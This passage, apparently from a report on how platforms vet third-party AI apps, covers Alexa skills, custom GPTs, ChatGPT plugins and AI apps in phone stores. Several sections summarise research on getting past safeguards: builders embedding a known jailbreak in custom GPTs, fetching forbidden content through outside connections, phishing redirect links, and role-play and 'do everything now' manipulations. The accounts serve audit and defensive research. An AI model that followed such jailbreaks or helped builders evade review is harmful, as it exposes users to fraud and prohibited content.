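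Cheng and colleagues could only infer why so much prohibited content passed review. Testers normally heard fewer than three replies from a skill. Their decisions were also inconsistent. Amazon rejected a skill called "Surprising Art facts" first under the rule against hate speech in any skill, then under the rule against it in children's skills, and then approved it with the same content. The researchers also submitted 20 skills, each breaking a different rule, from one account within ten minutes, and Amazon approved all 20 that day.

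The reviewers also seem to have trusted the developer's form too much. When one children's skill asked for a full name, somebody on Amazon's side, or an automated tool, gave one, and the skill stored it. Amazon approved the skill even though it had no privacy policy and the developer had stated on the form that it didn't collect personal information.

The researchers also suggest a commercial motive. Amazon rewarded developers who produced many skills, and a strict review would have slowed the growth of its store, which had more than 100,000. This is plausible, but the evidence for hurried testing is much stronger than the evidence for the motive.

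Amazon told the researchers that it had added certification checks, and Google said it would keep improving its processes. Google also removed one children's action that the researchers had found in its store and paid them a bounty for reporting the problems. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment, so it is hard to tell whether Amazon's extra checks worked.

Users expected more from these reviews than they got. In a survey for the same study, 71 percent of 101 Alexa users and 90 percent of 102 Google Assistant users said they definitely or probably trusted the company to detect inappropriate content. An injured user could cite such trust as evidence of having relied on the review.

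### What researchers found in the stores

Surveys of the stores differ widely in how many problem skills they find, largely because researchers counted different things. *SkillScanner* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) summarises several. SkillExplorer, a tool that talks to skills, tested 28,904 Alexa skills and found that 1,141, or about 4 percent, collected personal information without disclosing it. Another tool, Vitas, found problems in 51 percent of 41,581 skills, but it counted quitting unexpectedly as a problem. *SkillDetective* (2022) found 6,079 rule-breaking skills. It also found that 3,473 Alexa skills broke the rule against asking users for a good rating, a violation that is annoying but unlikely to injure anyone.

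Lentzsch and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, gathered 90,194 skills from the stores of seven countries and identified 262 that requested access to personal data and had incomplete privacy policies. They also found that a developer could publish a skill under any name, which undermines users' trust in familiar brands, as well as Amazon's legal protection. The Hacker News' *ALERT* (2021) reported the same finding about names. Cheng and colleagues noted that Amazon did not verify the details developers gave when they opened an account. Even an unlimited indemnity is worth nothing to Amazon if the developer gave a false name and address.

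Skills for children have had the closest scrutiny and face stricter rules. American law requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. Amazon forbids children's skills from collecting such information without verified consent, and says that none of the skills in its Kids+ subscription collects any.

In July 2020 the Alexa store had 3,401 children's skills. Cheng and colleagues tested 755 of them. They chose skills that either had a privacy policy, and so might collect data, or had an average rating below three stars. They found 31 that broke a rule. Of these, 18 asked for personal details such as a name or age, nine carried advertising or sent children to outside content, and four asked for a five-star rating. Another 34 did not work.

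The 31 skills are 4 percent of those tested. The true rate for the whole children's section could be lower, because the researchers picked skills that looked suspicious, or higher, because they did not measure how many violations their software missed. They also tested all 114 of Google's children's actions and found one violation. That fits Google's higher catch rate for children's actions, though it could also mean that fewer careless developers applied.

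Complaints do not reliably fix problems that reviewers miss. Seymour and colleagues mention a skill called "Praise Me", which prompted users for personal data and whose privacy policy link led to a pornography site. It was still doing so more than two years after researchers reported it.

### Faults that disappeared before publication

Liao and colleagues came closest to finding evidence in Amazon's favour. Their tool, SkillScanner, reads a skill's source code, so it can find faults that testing by conversation might miss. It flagged 1,328 violations in 786 of the 2,451 skills they scanned, all of which had code posted on GitHub by their developers. Most of these skills had never reached the store, and some were only exercises, so the figures do not measure how common violations are among released skills.

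But 93 of the skills had reached the store. In 14 of those, the GitHub code lacked a privacy policy or used a forbidden name, but the published version fixed the problem. Four others were published with their faults uncorrected. Two had incomplete privacy policies, and two were health skills without the required medical disclaimer.

Liao and colleagues suggest that Amazon may have rejected the 14 until their developers fixed them. The developers might also have noticed the faults themselves, or never updated the copy on GitHub. Amazon's review probably deserves some credit, because a reviewer can spot a missing policy or a bad name in the submission without talking to the skill. A missing disclaimer is just as easy to spot, but two skills without one still passed.

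Many developers break the rules because they don't know them. Liao and colleagues surveyed 34 developers, and 33 said they were at least somewhat aware that Amazon had rules. When shown examples, only seven recognised that a skill must not offer to call emergency responders, and only one knew that it must not predict a baby's gender.

About a third of the violations came from code that developers had copied. These included 81 violations in 71 skills, copied from 42 sample skills in GitHub accounts that appear to be Amazon's own. Amazon was the cheapest cost avoider for these violations, since correcting 42 samples takes far less work than catching every copy.

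### Changes after approval

Even a thorough review would cover a skill only as it was at the time. Developers must get a new certification to change a live skill's front end, but not its back end. If the back end runs on the developer's server, Amazon has no direct way to know that it has changed.

Cheng and colleagues submitted a children's skill to Amazon that asked only for a first name, but they had built a slot that would also accept surnames, streets and cities. After Amazon approved the skill, they changed the question on their server, and the skill collected a full name and saved it to a database. Only the researchers used the skill, and they deleted the data.

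The front end limited them somewhat, because Alexa passes on only the kinds of speech that the developer declared in advance. A reviewer who looked closely at that slot could have become suspicious. But this doesn't protect against bad advice, because a skill can change its answers without a new slot. Dosewell could replace a correct warning about ibuprofen with a false reassurance without changing anything Amazon had reviewed.

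A skill's answers can change after certification even if its developer has no bad intent, so a certificate is weak evidence of what the skill will say months later. The developer may fix one bug and introduce another. An intruder may get into the server and change the replies without the developer noticing. If the skill gets its answers from a base model, they can also change whenever the model's developer updates it.

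### Remedies and their costs

Cheng and colleagues recommend certifying every change, which would delay repairs as well as malicious changes. If each review takes five business days, a developer who discovers a dangerous answer on Monday can't release a correction until the following week. Amazon lets developers return to an earlier approved version without another review, but this helps only if that version was safe.

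A platform can certify changes only if it knows about them. Seymour and colleagues therefore propose running skills on the platform's own computers. Developers of popular skills might have to pay for hosting, and the platform would need many more reviewers, at least at first. A hosted skill could still fetch its text from somewhere else.

Hosting a skill's code achieves little unless someone reads it. Amazon hosted the code for 203 of the 234 skills in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. It locked the code during the review and unlocked it afterwards, but nothing in the results suggests that anyone inspected it.

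Seymour and colleagues also suggest that developers supply a map of each skill's possible conversations, so that testers can follow every path. This would work for a quiz or a taxi booking, but would be much less useful for a skill built on a language model, which has no fixed list of replies.

Continuous testing, in which software keeps testing skills after release, looks more affordable. Liao and colleagues report that SkillDetective took about ten minutes per skill. At that speed, 100 machines could test a store of 100,000 skills in about a week. The larger cost would probably be the staff who check the results and deal with developers. The software would also have to test each skill enough times to get past a counter like the one that fooled Amazon's reviewers.

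### Alexa+ and the end of Google's actions

Google closed its platform for third-party conversational actions in June 2023, so its catch rate is now mainly of historical interest. Amazon is giving outside services a new way to join Alexa+, its assistant built on language models. It announced in July 2026 that they could connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets an AI model call outside software (*Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences*, 2026). The programme was still in preview, and Priceline, Headspace and Lyft were among the first companies due to start building with it later that year.

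The entry rules are stricter than the old store's. Amazon's *Policy Requirements* exclude add-ons aimed at children and those that mainly relay questions to another company's AI model without adding something of their own. Health add-ons must attribute medical information to an established source and carry a disclaimer, and a developer that gives drug dosages must document an affiliation with the manufacturer. Under these rules, a general chatbot with a medical name should not qualify, but Dosewell might because of its interaction database, as long as it gave no dosages.

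Amazon has also moved partway towards continuous review. According to Amazon's *Certify and Publish Your MCP Add-ons*, it will suppress a live add-on that falls below its standards, and in some cases the developer must then go through certification again. Developers must also submit their updates. But the outside service can still run on its owner's server, so Amazon can review a change only if the owner declares it or Amazon notices it.

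According to Amazon's *Build Alexa+ Add-ons*, a developer can start with tests that Amazon's software generates from the developer's description of the service. These tests are good for checking whether a hotel search returns hotels, but they are less likely to uncover a harmful answer that the developer never thought of.

The developer of an older skill wrote its replies, whereas an Alexa+ add-on can return data that Alexa turns into conversation. A review of the add-on alone would miss a mistake like the one in Vilnius, where Tarn's model turned an empty search result into a confident "yes". Amazon tells developers to return errors detailed enough for Alexa to ask a follow-up question, the precaution Dosewell lacked. As of July 2026, Amazon's performance criteria for these add-ons were still preliminary, and no outside researchers appear to have measured how often the new review catches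 problems.

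## Reviewing custom GPTs, plug-ins and apps in ChatGPT

OpenAI has let outside teams add to ChatGPT since 2023, first through plug-ins, later through custom GPTs, and now through a directory of apps, which it again calls plugins. Its position differs from Amazon's because a custom GPT's replies come mostly from OpenAI's own model, steered by the builder's instructions. When a custom GPT breaks OpenAI's rules, the fault may therefore lie with the builder, OpenAI's review or OpenAI's model.

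### Plug-ins and the GPT Store

Plug-ins connected ChatGPT to other companies' services, such as flight searches. Each plug-in's developer submitted a file describing the service and the requests it accepted, and OpenAI's rules required this description to match what the service did. Software and human reviewers checked each plug-in, and OpenAI then approved or banned it. OpenAI shut plug-ins down in the spring of 2024.

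By then OpenAI was promoting custom GPTs, which anyone with a paid account could make without programming. Users had made more than three million by January 2024, when OpenAI opened the GPT Store for builders to publish them.

OpenAI banned the use of GPTs to write malicious software, cheat in academic work or invade other people's privacy, among other things, and it restricted legal and medical advice. It also banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". To enforce these rules, it relied on automated systems, human reviewers and user reports, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI struggles to keep virtual romance in check*.

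Within two days of opening, the store contained chatbots called "Korean Girlfriend" and "Virtual Sweetheart" despite the ban on romance. A reviewer could have rejected both on their names alone. *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation* describes a later survey by the news site TechCrunch, which found numerous GPTs that appeared to break the rules. These examples show that the review missed obvious cases, but not how common those cases were.

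### GPTs that advertise misuse

*GPTRACKER*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues, is the largest attempt to count custom GPTs. Every two weeks from March to October 2024, the researchers' software searched the store for each of 10,000 common English words and recorded the GPTs that came up. After 16 rounds, they had found 755,297 GPTs. They could not see the builders' instructions, so they judged each GPT by its name, description and conversation starters, the sample prompts a builder offers new users.

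GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each GPT a risk score for each of 11 forbidden uses. To choose a cut-off, two of the researchers labelled 459 GPTs that scored at least 0.5 out of 1. A cut-off of 0.7 worked best. In that sample, 74 percent of the GPTs above it were misused, and these made up 83 percent of all the misused GPTs. The two researchers then read all 3,166 GPTs above the cut-off and kept only those that both considered misused. They agreed in 86 percent of cases.

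This left 2,051 misused GPTs from 1,634 builders, or 0.27 percent of those collected. Some belonged to more than one category.

| Category | Misused GPTs |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 |
| Fraud | 544 |
| Economic harm, such as gambling | 338 |
| Pornography | 174 |
| Physical harm | 156 |
| Malware | 148 |
| Hate speech | 123 |
| Privacy violation | 50 |
| Political lobbying | 26 |
| Government decisions | 8 |

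The eleventh category was child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found none.

The true number is probably higher, because a builder could escape the count by writing a bland description. The researchers also left out legal, financial and health advice, on which OpenAI's guidelines had become unclear, so a GPT that gave reckless advice about warfarin would not appear in the table. They cite an earlier manual review that found eight misused GPTs among 1,000, a higher rate but still below 1 percent.

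A GPT advertised for misuse does not always do what it advertises. Shen and colleagues tested the 1,314 misused GPTs that had conversation starters by sending each GPT its own starters. Among GPTs that used no extra tools, the researchers got answers to 84 percent of the starters about malware but only 46 percent of those about hate speech. OpenAI's model still refused many requests, even when the builder's instructions pushed it to answer.

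### How builders got past the review

Some builders found ways around the model's refusals. One conversation starter was a question about how to cross borders without legal permission. The standard GPT-4o refused to answer it, but the custom GPT complied because its builder had added a well-known jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to ignore its rules. Another GPT fetched pornography from a Japanese website through an outside connection, so OpenAI's model didn't have to produce any.

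The researchers suggest that outside connections make a GPT more likely to answer forbidden requests. GPTs using them answered every request about illegal activity, while GPTs without tools answered 77 percent. But only 49 of the 4,579 test conversations relied on outside connections alone, and for requests about economic harm, the answer rate was lower with them than without. The pornography case shows that the method can work, but the data are too limited to show how much it usually helps.

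Other builders hid their purpose completely. The researchers checked 26,275 web domains that appeared in the GPTs' listings and found 50 that at least four security vendors had labelled malicious. These were attached to 446 GPTs. One builder made 21 GPTs on subjects such as cryptocurrency and quantum computing, with arrows pointing to a link. The vendors considered the linked address harmless, but it redirected visitors to a phishing site.

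Vendors sometimes flag innocent sites, so some of the 446 GPTs may have been harmless. Even so, they show a weakness in domain verification, a common safeguard. OpenAI required builders to prove that they controlled any domain linked to their profile, which a phisher who owns a domain can easily do.

The researchers reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI had removed 1,316 of them, or 73 percent. It was the largest wave of removals the researchers had seen, and many of the GPTs had been available for months. OpenAI evidently agreed with most of the list, so its main problem was probably finding these GPTs rather than deciding what to do about them. Five builders made replacements for GPTs that OpenAI had removed. One of them published "Vortex GPT" on 3 August, after OpenAI took down "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" around the end of July.

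### GPTs that break the rules when asked

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested what GPTs would do if a user asked for something forbidden. They chose romance, cybersecurity and academic work because OpenAI had a rule for each. They searched for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", found 821 GPTs, and managed to test 782 of them.

For each GPT, the model GPT-4o wrote five direct requests to suit the GPT's title and description. It might ask a cybersecurity GPT, for example, how to build a tool that monitors somebody's online activity without consent. GPT-4o then judged the answers against the researchers' more detailed version of OpenAI's rules. A GPT failed if any of its five answers broke a rule.

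459 GPTs (58.7 percent) failed. The failure rate was 98 percent for romance, about two-thirds for academic work and 7.4 percent for cybersecurity.

The automated judge had an F1 score of 0.975 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged answers that were real violations with the share of real violations that the judge flagged. The researchers calculated it from only 40 answers labelled by one person, so the judge classified about 39 of them correctly. With so few answers, its true accuracy could plausibly be below 90 percent.

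Small errors by the judge also add up, because one bad answer out of five is enough to fail a GPT. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of acceptable answers, it would fail about 12 percent of GPTs that gave only acceptable answers. Only 7.4 percent of the cybersecurity GPTs failed, so the judge's false-alarm rate must have been below 2.5 percent, at least for cybersecurity.

The researchers had also planned to use indirect requests, such as asking how a character in a story might impersonate a bank. They dropped these requests after three of the researchers labelled a sample of the answers and agreed barely more often than chance on whether they broke the rules. A platform's reviewers will probably also struggle to agree on whether a piece of fiction breaks the rules.

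A bigger uncertainty is how to read the rules. OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated" to romance, but the researchers counted any romantic role-play as a violation. They also counted completed essays as academic dishonesty. One popular GPT, advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a full university essay on request. Submitting that essay as coursework would be cheating, but a teacher might want it as a class sample. The 58.7 percent includes answers that OpenAI might consider acceptable.

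### Faults that come from the base model

The study's comparison with ordinary ChatGPT is its most useful part for assigning responsibility. Rodriguez and colleagues repeated 688 of the 782 sets of requests on the base models GPT-4 and GPT-4o, without any builder's instructions. The table shows the results for GPT-4, which were almost identical to those for GPT-4o.

| | GPT-4 broke a rule | GPT-4 broke no rule |
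|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT broke a rule | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT broke no rule | 14 | 292 |

When a custom GPT failed, GPT-4 failed the same set of requests 91 percent of the time. The overall failure rate was about 53 percent for GPT-4 and 56 percent for the custom GPTs, so the builders' work made little difference. Even if OpenAI had deleted every GPT that failed, most users could still have got a similar answer by asking ChatGPT directly.

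The comparison records only whether each chatbot broke a rule at least once, so a mildly affectionate reply from GPT-4 counts the same as a custom GPT playing a devoted girlfriend. Some romance GPTs adopted a persona or advertised other companies' companion chatbots, which the base models did not do. It is also a little odd to say that GPT-4 violated a rule against GPTs dedicated to romance. The comparison is more convincing for academic work, since an essay is much the same whichever chatbot writes it.

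Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) reported results less favorable to builders in *Unsafe by Design?*. They drew a random sample of custom GPTs from an older collection and found 14,904 still available. They then tried seven kinds of manipulation, such as asking for instructions for explosives as part of a nostalgic role-play.

The percentages are based on 4,648 GPTs rather than the headline figure of 14,904, because the researchers tested only 200 from each of the two largest groups. Role-play worked on 96.5 percent, and 91.2 percent wrote a phishing email posing as a bank's security team. A request to "do everything now" and ignore all ethical limits worked on 6 percent.

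The researchers conclude that more than 95 percent of custom GPTs lack adequate protection. The risk to users is lower than that figure suggests, because one of the seven tests was whether a GPT would reveal its builder's instructions. Such a leak may let a competitor copy the GPT, but it rarely injures anyone.

They also tried the same manipulations on eight OpenAI base models. Role-play, the "do everything now" request and a disguised request for malicious code all worked on GPT-4, so custom GPTs could have inherited those weaknesses. But none of the eight base models wrote the phishing email, while nearly all the custom GPTs did. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Rodriguez and colleagues that customisation changes little.

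Ogundoyin and colleagues give a single verdict for each base model and manipulation, but a chatbot can refuse a request once and accept it the next time, which may be part of the explanation. OpenAI may also have been running different model versions in ChatGPT than in custom GPTs. Or a builder's instructions may really make the model more likely to accept some requests, such as writing a persuasive email, while barely affecting how it handles others. Telling these explanations apart would require repeated tests on the same day.

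Builders can also make a GPT safer. In the seven categories that the researchers tested in full, only 20 GPTs resisted every manipulation. Those that identified their base model reported the same models as the most vulnerable GPTs, which suggests that their builders had added protective instructions. This evidence is weak, because a chatbot's statement about its own model is not very reliable and more than half of the resistant GPTs didn't answer.

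### Why 0.27 percent and 58.7 percent can both be right

These studies seem to disagree wildly about how many GPTs are a problem, but they looked at different GPTs and counted different things.

| | GPTs examined | Method | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 from across the store | Read the listing | Openly offering a forbidden use | 0.27% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 from three risky categories | Asked five direct questions | At least one answer that broke a rule | 58.7% |
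| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 4,648 from a random sample | Tried seven manipulations | Giving in to role-play | 96.5% |

For example, the document tool counted towards the 58.7 percent because it wrote an essay when asked, but it would not have counted towards the 0.27 percent because its listing advertised nothing forbidden.

The study's 58.7 percent figure does not apply to custom GPTs in general, because the researchers searched for GPTs with names like "girlfriend". The OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, wrongly presents it as a general figure.

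A platform should care about both kinds of figure. The 0.27 percent is closer to a prevalence and shows roughly how much work a better review of listings would involve. The 58.7 percent indicates that even a perfect review of listings would leave most of the bad answers in place. Outsiders can't calculate a catch rate from either figure because they don't know how many GPTs OpenAI's review stopped.

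### What this means for a platform that owns the model

OpenAI was in an unusually good position to prevent these violations because it ran the store, wrote the rules and trained the model. Where a violation came from GPT-4 itself, no one could have found the cause by checking the builder's configuration. In Calabresi's terms, OpenAI was the cheapest cost avoider for most of the failures that Rodriguez and colleagues found, although its contract makes the builder responsible.

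OpenAI doesn't necessarily have to retrain the model every time ChatGPT breaks one of the company's rules. It could drop the rule. Or, since plenty of people have honest reasons to ask ChatGPT for an essay, it could put a stricter filter on GPTs aimed at students.

For jailbreaks, phishing links and romantic personas, the builder is mostly to blame, and OpenAI was responsible for catching them. To tell whether a fault comes from the builder or the model, a platform can send the same request several times to both the custom GPT and the plain model. If both give the bad answer, the model needs attention. If only the custom GPT does, the likely cause is the builder's instructions, files or connected service. Larch, the phone company that licenses its model from Tarn, could run the same comparison but would need Tarn to repair the model.

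Rodriguez and colleagues spent only $10.06 on writing the requests and judging the answers for all 782 GPTs. At that price, testing all 755,297 GPTs that Shen and colleagues collected would cost less than $10,000, plus the computing needed for the GPTs' own answers. OpenAI would spend more on deciding what to do about the GPTs that failed. Outsiders can't test them all because OpenAI limits how many messages an account can send. Shen and colleagues estimated that sending just one message to every GPT would have taken them four to six years.

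OpenAI was much slower to act on this study than on the list of openly misused GPTs. Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI, which replied five days later and asked them to report each GPT separately through a public form, which was impractical for so many. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs were gone from the store, including one that offered sexual guidance to teenagers. OpenAI may have disagreed with the researchers' reading of its rules. It may also have seen little point in removing GPTs that behaved much like ChatGPT, though it has not said so.

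### The directory that is replacing custom GPTs

OpenAI's main change in 2026 has been to replace custom GPTs. People with personal accounts can no longer create or publish them, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. Most Enterprise customers have been unable to create them since 26 October, and their existing GPTs are due to be retired on 11 December, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. Some government customers and others with an approved delay have until February 2027. OpenAI describes the replacement as a way to combine instructions, reference files and connected apps, and does not present it as a response to misuse.

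The replacement began as an app directory. OpenAI started accepting submissions on 17 December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI now calls the products plugins. A plugin can connect ChatGPT to an outside server through the Model Context Protocol, which Amazon also uses for Alexa+. A plugin can also contain written instructions for particular tasks, which OpenAI calls skills but which are unrelated to Alexa skills.

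Developers must submit much more than the builder of a custom GPT did. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires them to verify their identity and prove that they control the server's web domain. For a plugin with a server, they must also supply a test account, a video demonstration and eight test cases. The plugin should work in five of these cases and decline or ask for clarification in the other three.

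Software checks a plugin's listing, its instructions and its server's tools, which are the actions the server can perform for ChatGPT. Human reviewers then test the plugin. A developer whose plugin is rejected can appeal by replying to OpenAI's email.

The rules are also longer. Under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, every plugin must suit users aged 13 to 17 and may not target younger children. Developers may not use plugins to show advertisements, collect passwords or protected health information, give ChatGPT hidden instructions, or steer it away from competitors. They also may not imply that OpenAI made or endorsed the plugin, a rule that helps users know who is behind it.

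The guidelines require accurate results but, unlike Amazon's rules for Alexa+, have no section on medical advice. Developers must provide a customer support contact, so a user's complaint about a bad answer may reach the developer before it reaches OpenAI.

The biggest improvement is that, after publication, OpenAI scans each plugin's server every day and holds back changes to a tool that fail the automated checks. New tools stay unavailable until approved, and existing ones keep their old descriptions while a change is on hold. Amazon had no comparable check on an Alexa skill's back end. OpenAI also bars developers from hiding several functions behind one general-purpose tool.

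But as OpenAI describes it, the daily scan checks a tool's name, description and similar details, so it would probably miss a change in the tool's answers. If Dosewell's drug-interaction tool started returning "safe" for ibuprofen and warfarin, its description would still be accurate. The eight test cases might not catch the error either, because Dosewell chose them.

OpenAI requires every plugin to have a privacy policy, but such policies can be inadequate. It also required them for custom GPTs that connected to outside services, and *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) found that those services collected a lot of personal data, which the policies often failed to disclose properly. Identity checks should deter some phishers and make it easier to find a developer after an accident. No one seems to have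 measured yet how many bad plugins the new review stops or how many are in the directory.

### Old findings and new models

All three studies tested models that ChatGPT no longer uses, so their percentages are out of date. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ordinary chats in February 2026 and, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, from business customers' custom GPTs on 3 April. A newer model may well refuse to write the phishing email, and it may also write a better essay.

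The findings about evasion should last longer. A link that redirects to a phishing site works the same way whichever model is running, and so does a harmless-sounding description of a harmful product. Inheritance should also persist in some form, because OpenAI's model still decides when to call a plugin and usually writes the text the user reads.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the custom GPTs that had relied on it began answering with a different model, even if their builders had changed nothing. The switch presumably removed some faults and may have introduced others. An outside team that tested a GPT's drug advice in January could not rely on the results in March. A platform that changes its model therefore needs to repeat its safety tests on the plugins that depend on that model, and give their developers time to do the same.

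## Reviewing AI apps in phone app stores

Chatbots and AI image tools also reach people as ordinary phone apps. Apple and Google review these apps before publishing them in the App Store and Google Play. Both companies ban "nudify" apps, which alter photos of clothed people to make them appear naked. Outsiders can test how well the stores enforce this ban by searching for such apps and trying them on pictures of people who don't exist.

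### What a reviewer can try

A developer submits the program that runs on the phone, a store listing, and answers to questions about privacy and age suitability. If the app needs a login, the developer also supplies a test account. Apple expects the app's servers to be running during the review. The AI model usually stays on a server belonging to the developer or a company such as OpenAI, so the store never receives it. A reviewer can test the model only by sending requests and reading the replies, much as Amazon's testers do with an Alexa skill.

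As with a skill's back end, the developer can later change the remote model, its instructions or its filters without another review. Apple holds developers responsible for everything in their apps, but this rule doesn't help a reviewer predict how a remote model will behave later.

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires developers of generative AI apps to prevent their apps from generating anything that Google Play forbids, such as content that exploits children. They must also let users report offensive output without leaving the app. These reports go to the developer, who is supposed to use them to improve the app's filters. Android Developers Blog (2024) warned that Google could reject or remove apps that don't comply.

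In-app reporting works for an honest developer whose chatbot occasionally insults people. It does little to stop nudify apps, because the user who asked for the picture has no reason to report it and the woman in the photo may not know the app exists. It would not have helped Nadia either, because someone who needs to ask about ibuprofen is unlikely to recognize wrong advice about it.

Apple relies on its broader rules for user-generated content, which require much the same filtering and reporting as its guideline 4.7. Since June 2026, Apple has also been able to demand a moderation plan from a developer and remove the app until the developer complies, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

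Apple's most specific rule about outside AI, guideline 5.1.2(i), requires an app to get the user's permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Apple revised the guideline in November 2025. A developer who posted a rejection notice in *My App Review Rejection*, on Apple's forum, had to explain what data the app would send and name the recipient. Google added a matching rule in July 2026, according to QAwerk's *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*.

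This rule is easier to check than a chatbot's answers, because a reviewer can see whether the app asks for permission. But if an app sends the data to its developer's own server first, the reviewer can't see where it goes from there. Developers can also find the review process baffling. In *iOS App Review*, one developer describes receiving the same rejection after every attempt to fix the problem.

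### Age ratings

Both stores base age ratings on what developers tell them about their apps. Google says the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings in its store, but those ratings also depend on the developer's answers. With a chatbot, even an honest developer may get those answers wrong, because the developer may not know everything a licensed model will produce.

The Tech Transparency Project, an advocacy group that investigates large technology companies, tested these ratings with four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. Two accounts had parental controls, which limited them to apps rated suitable for his age and required a parent to approve each download. The group's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that the four accounts had access to 135 nudify apps in total. The Apple account with parental controls downloaded 24 of them and the Google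 account with parental controls downloaded 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026). Parental approval is weak protection here because a parent who checks the rating will see that the app is rated suitable for the child's age.

No one appears to have done a similar audit of the age ratings of companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners. The Tech Transparency Project came across several in an earlier investigation but did not chat with them. It did test the photo editor in one app that Google Play offered to users aged 13 and up. The app rejected a request to undress a woman but accepted one to put her in a bikini.

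Companion chatbots would be harder to audit than photo-editing apps, because a conversation can stay harmless for days before becoming unsuitable. Many of these chatbot apps let users design characters. Since November 2025, Apple has required apps to restrict access by age when creators' content exceeds the app's rating, according to Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use*. That rule could cover some user-designed characters, but the app still has to recognise which ones are unsuitable.

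### What Apple's yearly figures measure

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives unusually detailed figures for the whole store, though not for AI apps separately.

| Apple's App Store, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 |
| Rejections under the safety rules | 151,159 |
| Submissions approved after a rejection | 387,087 |
| Apps removed from the store | 166,899 |
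| Removals for fraud | 90,608 |
| Removals in a clean-up of outdated apps | 72,271 |
| Removals for sexual and pornographic content | 360 |

Apple rejected 23 percent of submissions. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports that the rejections included more than 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates, and that Apple used both people and AI to review them. The largest group of rejections fell under Apple's "performance" rules, which cover faults such as crashes and unfinished features. A developer can submit the same app several times, so the roughly two million rejections do not represent that many different apps.

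The 23 percent does not measure what share of rule-breaking submissions Apple's reviewers caught. Apple could calculate that share only if it knew how many such submissions they approved, and nobody knows that. Apple's table would list the same 151,159 safety rejections whether reviewers caught 99 percent of unsafe submissions and wrongly approved about 1,500, or caught about half and wrongly approved 150,000.

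The number of apps Apple removes doesn't show how many bad apps its review missed, because Apple can remove only those that somebody has noticed. Some of the removed apps may also have followed the rules when Apple reviewed them. Google said it stopped 2.36 million rule-breaking apps from reaching Google Play in 2024, but that figure also includes only the apps that were caught.

Apple and Google could test their app reviewers by secretly submitting apps that break the stores' rules, as Cheng and colleagues did with Alexa skills, but neither company appears to have published such a test.

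### Nudify apps that a search could find

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's app stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the top results and dozens of apps from a list CNBC had shared, using AI-generated pictures of women and only the apps' free features. Its report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, identified 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could show a woman naked, partly naked or in minimal clothing.

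The group found 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores. According to the analytics firm AppMagic, people downloaded them more than 705 million times and spent $117 million in them. Apple and Google take up to 30 percent of this spending, so their combined share could have been as much as $35 million. Most of the downloads may have had nothing to do with nudity, because many of the apps are general video makers or face-swap tools, which place one person's face on another's body.

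Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps, though the Tech Transparency Project counted 27. Google removed 31. Each company removed more than half of the apps the group had reported. Apple's 27 removals equal 7.5 percent of the apps it reported removing for sexual content in 2025, although it may have recorded some nudify apps under other rules.

For an April report, the group searched again, this time testing the top ten results for each of seven terms. Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* found that about 40 percent of the apps in each store's results could undress women in images. Both stores also ran advertisements for such apps, and their search boxes suggested phrases that led to more of them. Apple sells and places the advertisements in its own store, so it was promoting apps that its own rules prohibited.

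These surveys don't show how common nudify apps are in the stores as a whole, because the group looked where it expected to find them. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, used a less suspicious search term, "face swap". They collected 420 apps and tested the 155 that worked and let users combine two photos of their own. They tried four pairs of AI-generated images in each app, paying for subscriptions where necessary. If an app returned an unexplained error, they tried clothed pictures to find out whether it had blocked the nudity or was broken.

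| Survey (2026) | Apps examined | Apps that produced forbidden images | Removed after contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January | Top results for explicit terms, plus CNBC's list | 47 Apple, 55 Google | 27 Apple, 31 Google |
| Tech Transparency Project, April | Top ten results for seven terms | 18 of 46 Apple, 20 of 49 Google | 15 Apple, 7 Google |
| Daffalla and colleagues, May | 155 face-swap apps | 80% of Apple's, 59% of Google's | Not applicable |
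| Tech Transparency Project, October | Top 15 results for 14 terms, on a teenager's accounts | 135 across both stores | Some; no total given |

None of the face-swap apps described itself as a nudify app, so a reviewer who read only the listings would have found nothing wrong. Testing each app with a single nude picture would have exposed most of the unsafe ones. Many of their developers may never have added a filter. When the Tech Transparency Project contacted the Polish developer of a dress-up app in January, he agreed that the app "should not behave in this way" and released a stricter Android version that day.

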